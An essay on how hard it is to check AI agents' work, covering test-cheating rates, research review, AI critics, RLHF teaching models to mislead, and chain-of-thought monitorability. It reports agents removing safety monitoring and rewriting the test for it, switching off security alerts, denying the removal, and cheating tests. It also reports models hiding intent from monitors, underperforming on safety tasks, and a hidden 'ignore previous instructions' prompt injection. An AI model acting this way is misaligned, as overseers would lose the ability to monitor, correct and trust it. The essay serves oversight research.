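An agent can also make its code pass its tests by cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Agents have less reason to cheat on ordinary tasks, but a company that relies on tests alone may not notice when they do.

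### Research

Research often has no equivalent of a test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computers for its experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

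The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent chose its data and experiments in ways its reviewer found bizarre. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

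The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also a small sample. The study is still evidence of how much effort checking takes. Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because they had already spent months on the same questions, and the grading took days. This fits the first item on Wentworth's list, since the people best able to judge the work were those who had done it themselves.

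Reviewers without that preparation often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If checking research were easy, two groups of experts would agree more often.

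Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, consider what this means for research on whether AI systems are safe. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture shows a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because reviewers then approve the same errors repeatedly.

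An AI system's errors will probably be harder to spot than a person's. Developers train AI systems to win people's approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be those that people overlook. The systems also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers do not know to look for them. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

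A reviewer can also check every study correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten safety studies. If the studies are independent, it passes all ten about 0.1% of the time. But suppose all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and the model would pass every study if it were false. Then the model passes all ten at least 10% of the time. Even if each paper states its own uncertainty accurately, the reviewer still has to notice the shared assumption.

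Bowkis and colleagues mostly argue their case rather than measure it, and human science has the same weaknesses. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, and eventually corrected the mistake because they could keep testing the idea. A company that wrongly concludes a powerful AI system is safe may not get a second attempt.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for errors in a piece of work and describes them to a person. The person can then check whether a particular line has a fault, rather than whether the whole work has none. Debate uses the same idea, with an opponent as the critic.

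In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than the people paid to review the same code. When the bugs had occurred naturally, judges preferred the model's criticism to a person's 63% of the time. But the model also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

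The more false alarms a critic raises, the less time it saves. If the programmer needs twenty minutes to read a change and two minutes to check each reported fault, a critic that reports three faults saves her fourteen minutes, and one that reports ten saves her no time. She saves time only if she doesn't read the rest of the change, so she will miss any fault the critic missed.

Current models can find subtle errors. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether one step of the Navier–Stokes paper matched its Lean code, it found the difference between four derivatives and five in under three and a half minutes and gave the line numbers. They had told it which step to check and that they suspected a mismatch, so the example doesn't show how often it would find a mismatch without those hints or report one that wasn't there.

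In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. An agent's own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents treated them all alike, mostly responding with added caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the study cannot show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

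The same doubt applies to a test by the mathematician Melissa Lee. According to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results in OpenAI's October release, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Only a mathematician who works through the proof, or a Lean proof of the result, could settle whether the model found a real error or raised a false alarm.

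Authors can also manipulate a critic. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in one of its figures, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. It told any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and be favourable. The publisher later retracted the published paper. An agent that knew a critic would read its code could hide a similar instruction there.

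### What makes a task cheap to check

The cheapest checks have a standard that someone fixed before the work began, such as the statement of a theorem. It also helps if a person can confirm each piece without the others, and if failures show up soon enough to correct. Few oversight tasks have all of these features:

| What the overseer wants to confirm | What she can check it against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
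| A reported fault is real | the line in question | a few minutes |
| A theorem with a Lean proof is true | the statement and definitions | low |
| A change does what the user asked | tests, or trying it out | low if the request was precise |
| A change does nothing harmful besides | every line and the code it affects | high |
| A research result is sound and important | the judgement of experts | days, and often months of preparation |
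| A set of studies shows that an AI system is safe | no settled standard | unknown |

Christiano's argument holds well for the upper rows of the table, but an overseer's most important questions are mostly in the lower ones. She can move some tasks up by writing her requirements in a form that software can check. If the bank limits login sessions to thirty minutes, a program can check each change against that limit in a fraction of a second. An AI system could propose fifty such rules, and she could read them all in less time than one 600-line change. She would then have to decide whether the list was complete, which is another claim that nothing is missing.

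## Whether an overseer can rely on inference when the speaker is an AI

The programmer would often need less than twenty minutes to check a 600-line change by a colleague she has known for years. She knows what he takes for granted about the website, so she can predict most of what he wrote and read closely only what she didn't expect. An overseer who could infer an AI system's premises and use them to interpret the rest of its output would save time in the same way.

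Suppose the agent's summary says that customers now stay signed in and that an old function has a new name. The programmer can infer that the agent considers long sessions harmless on this site. She then knows to look at the session settings. If they take up 30 of the 600 lines, her review takes one minute instead of twenty.

This shortcut depends on three assumptions. The agent has to be a cooperative speaker, one that tells her what she needs to know and doesn't mislead her. It has to take roughly the same things for granted as she does, or she has to know where they differ. And its words have to reflect the reasoning that led to the change. People can usually rely on all three with a close colleague, but AI systems satisfy each only in part.

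### Three ways to listen

Sperber describes two strategies that are more careful than naive optimism, which trusts the speaker to be both competent and benevolent. A cautiously optimistic listener still assumes that the speaker means well, but allows that he may not know what is on her mind. She asks which interpretation he could have expected her to reach. A sophisticated listener assumes only that the speaker wants to seem competent and benevolent.

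In Sperber's example, Carol and John are at a party that bores her. At 11:30 she tells him, "It's late," hoping he will think of the babysitter, who usually leaves at midnight. Carol has arranged for the babysitter to stay until one but doesn't know that John has found out. If John assumed that Carol would never mislead him, he would look for some other meaning and misunderstand her. As a sophisticated listener, he works out what she wants him to believe without believing it.

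An overseer can treat an agent's summary the same way, by asking what it would lead her to believe and then whether that is true. But this saves her less time, because she can answer the first question from the summary but has to go back to the code to answer the second.

### Models trained for approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can raise its score by giving answers that are correct or that only seem correct.

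Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens. One of their models answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from a model before or after RLHF.

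| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. If half the programs are wrong and evaluators approve 80% of the correct ones (an invented figure), wrong programs rise from 27% to 37% of those approved.

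The student evaluators tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs had a more tangled structure, so the students relied on the tests they wrote, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. On questions about the stories, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

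This result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories short. By another model's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions then lacked the information needed to answer them. The reward model never received the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

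Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but its accuracy didn't fall, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the earlier drop. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also looked at the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun it.

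Chandna and colleagues published another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, with a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend their design. They say that many developers truncate long inputs, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long text. The second point has some merit, since the stories average about 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words, and a rater reading 238 words a minute would read only about 700 words in three minutes. But a rater who can choose which fifth of a story to read is still much better off than one who sees none of it.

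Together, the two results suggest that training for approval rewards accuracy when raters can check the answers and persuasion when they can't. Even the critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. This incentive is more of a worry for long agent tasks than for short questions, because few raters have time to check the long tasks.

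### How cooperative current systems are

AI systems have become good at persuading people, and in several experiments they did so at least as well as humans. An overseer who finds an AI's summary convincing has therefore learned less from her reaction than she might think, because a persuasive system can argue for false conclusions as well as true ones. Being persuasive doesn't show that AI systems mislead people.

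Most of the dishonesty that researchers find in ordinary use is simple. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model pretending to have completed a task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, also measured how often models secretly withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. After OpenAI trained its model o3 to read and reason about rules against this, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of that improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

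An omission can mislead a reader as much as a false statement can. When a colleague mentions no obstacles, a listener infers that he met none. In OpenAI's tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. An overseer who assumes that no mention of obstacles means there were none will therefore be wrong more often with the newer models.

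### Shared language and unshared premises

The best argument for relying on inference to understand an AI is that it learned language from people. Xie and Alanwar compare language to a codebook, in which each word points to an entry that speaker and listener share. Language models learn the structure of this codebook from text. They are also the best current models of how the brain's language areas respond to words. So when an agent writes "log in" or "session", the programmer can be fairly confident that it uses the words as she does.

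Models also predict human readers well. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model wrote programs that passed tests it had never seen, apparently because it had learned what kind of test people write. In Sperber's terms, such a speaker is competent. If he is also benevolent, he can choose the words most likely to give the reader the right idea, but if he isn't, his competence makes him more dangerous to a naive optimist.

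Sharing a vocabulary with people doesn't give an agent the background facts about a particular company or task. A model can learn from its training text that banks log customers out quickly, but not whether a given website serves a bank's customers or people looking for recipes. Xie and Alanwar also cite evidence that models group things into the same categories as people but lose some of people's finer distinctions.

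Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show how this can go wrong. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* (2026), a Czech summary of the company's report, describes a researcher who asked the model GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' Slack reactions into test tasks and told it not to send anything. The researcher presumably meant messages to colleagues, but after 82 more messages, while repairing some software, the agent applied the instruction to the automatic alerts to the security team about misbehaving agents and had them switched off.

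In the other incident, GPT-6 Astra had to add a procedure from a reference program to a developer's code. The reference program had no safety monitoring, so the agent removed the monitoring from the developer's code too. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitoring with one that checked for its absence. Another agent had told it not to switch the monitor off even temporarily. GPT-6 Astra had considered whether the monitoring was protected, but read the assignment as permission to remove it.

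Both agents understood the words. Each inferred something the person had left unsaid, as a human listener would, but the inference apparently differed from what the person had in mind.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought reliably gave the reasons for an action, an overseer could read the model's premises there instead of guessing them.

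Early experiments gave reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and accuracy on some sets of tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models justified the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

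A chain of thought can leave out some reasons and still be useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often stated their intentions plainly, writing "Let's hack" before they cheated on a coding task, and that another model could read this and flag it. When the researchers penalised such thoughts in training, most of the cheating continued but the models hid their intent. The company therefore recommended leaving chains of thought alone in training. About forty researchers from several organisations made a similar case in a July 2025 position paper, which, according to TNW (2026), called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity.

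Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can tell important things about its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. For a while the evidence was encouraging. A model that can't control what it writes in its chain of thought is less able to hide anything, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported that models became less able to control their chains of thought when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, this ability fell more than tenfold during training by trial and error.

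OpenAI's newer models are harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors. They found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text. Astra also behaved better overall, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks.

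An overseer may therefore face fewer bad actions but find each one harder to recognise from the reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals 80% of these cases, so 20 go unnoticed. If Astra misbehaves in 50 of the same tasks and its reasoning reveals 60% of these cases, 20 also go unnoticed. These figures are invented, but they show that better behaviour can make up for less informative reasoning, up to a point.

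OpenAI expects the decline in monitorability to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. They found that better base models need the written steps less, and that training by trial and error can increase models' control over what they write. The second finding differs from the March result for the small open model, so the effect may depend on the model and the training. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

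An AI may leave out a reason without deliberately hiding it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI report on coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 16% of the grading criteria when the purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was to make AI safe. In most of the real sessions where researchers had noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly.

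If he is right, the model acted on the premise that the task looked suspicious but mostly left it unsaid. Mowshowitz notes that its reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt. A reader alert to premises might have given that doubt more weight than one looking for a stated plan to underperform.

### Explanations and misplaced trust

An explanation can help an overseer see what to check, but it can also convince her that she doesn't need to. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. The same happened to Google DeepMind's fact-checkers when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

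Readers also judge explanations by features that have little to do with their accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was correct. In another study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People also prefer and trust models that tend to agree with them.

Other results are more favourable. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people work on mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, because following the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. This fits the other findings if the value of an explanation depends on whether it makes the answer easier to check. The programmer can check "Sessions now last thirty days, set in line 212 of the second file" in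 seconds by reading that line, whereas "Session handling now follows best practice" sounds reassuring but gives her nothing to look up.

### Writing down an expectation first

An overseer can keep some of the saving from inference if she supplies some of the premises herself. Before opening the change or its summary, the programmer could take a minute to write down that she expects sessions to last at most thirty minutes, only the login code to change, and every existing test to stay. The thirty-day session would then contradict her first expectation. If she read the summary first, she might adopt the agent's view that long sessions are harmless and see nothing unusual about thirty days.

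Reasonable evidence supports this safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think for themselves, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, but liked them less. The experiment involved short, separate decisions, so it is weaker evidence about a 600-line change.

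### Asking for premises and testing them

The programmer could also ask the agent to list what it assumed. She could read ten assumptions of fifteen words each in less than forty seconds, and one might be that the site holds nothing sensitive.

She can't simply trust the list. GPT-6 Astra removed the monitoring from the developer's code, then reported the job as finished without mentioning the removal. When the developer asked directly whether it had removed the monitoring, it said no. This case shows that a direct question isn't a sufficient check, though it doesn't show how often agents answer falsely.

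An agent may also tell the overseer what she seems to want to hear. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if each round of human input pushes a model towards agreement, oversight that relies on this input could make the problem worse. It is therefore better to ask "How long should a session last on this site, and why?" than "You do know this is a bank, don't you?", which reveals the answer she expects.

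Testing a stated premise means using it to predict particular lines and then reading them. How much she learns depends on which lines she picks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent was really working from a different premise, and that if the stated one is correct, each prediction comes true 95% of the time. She checks three lines, and all three match:

- If each line would match only 40% of the time under the other premise, the chance that the stated premise is wrong falls from 10% to 0.8%.
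- If each line would match 90% of the time under the other premise, it falls only to 8.6%.

The renamed functions are lines of the second kind, since the agent would have renamed them whatever its premise about security. The programmer could check all 580 without learning whether the agent was working from the premise that the site belongs to a bank. She learns far more from the session length or the handling of forgotten passwords, because the two premises lead to different code there.

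### Reading closely where a prediction fails

An overseer who has written down her expectations can skim what matches them and slow down for what doesn't. If 20 of the 600 lines surprise her and she spends 30 seconds on each, they take her ten minutes, and each gets about fifteen times as much attention as it would if she divided her time evenly among all the lines.

The evidence for this safeguard is indirect and mixed. Chess masters and experienced listeners use their expectations to interpret familiar material. But a surprise reveals a wrong premise only if that premise leads to a wrong prediction, and the students who read about Rocky mostly found that one interpretation fitted every sentence. A more direct warning comes from the evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues, who often began by looking where programs usually go wrong. The trained model made fewer mistakes there, so its faults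 lay where the evaluators were less likely to look.

The programmer can partly protect herself by also reading a few randomly chosen lines that she thinks she could have predicted. If one of them differs from what she expected, she has reason to go back over the lines she skimmed.
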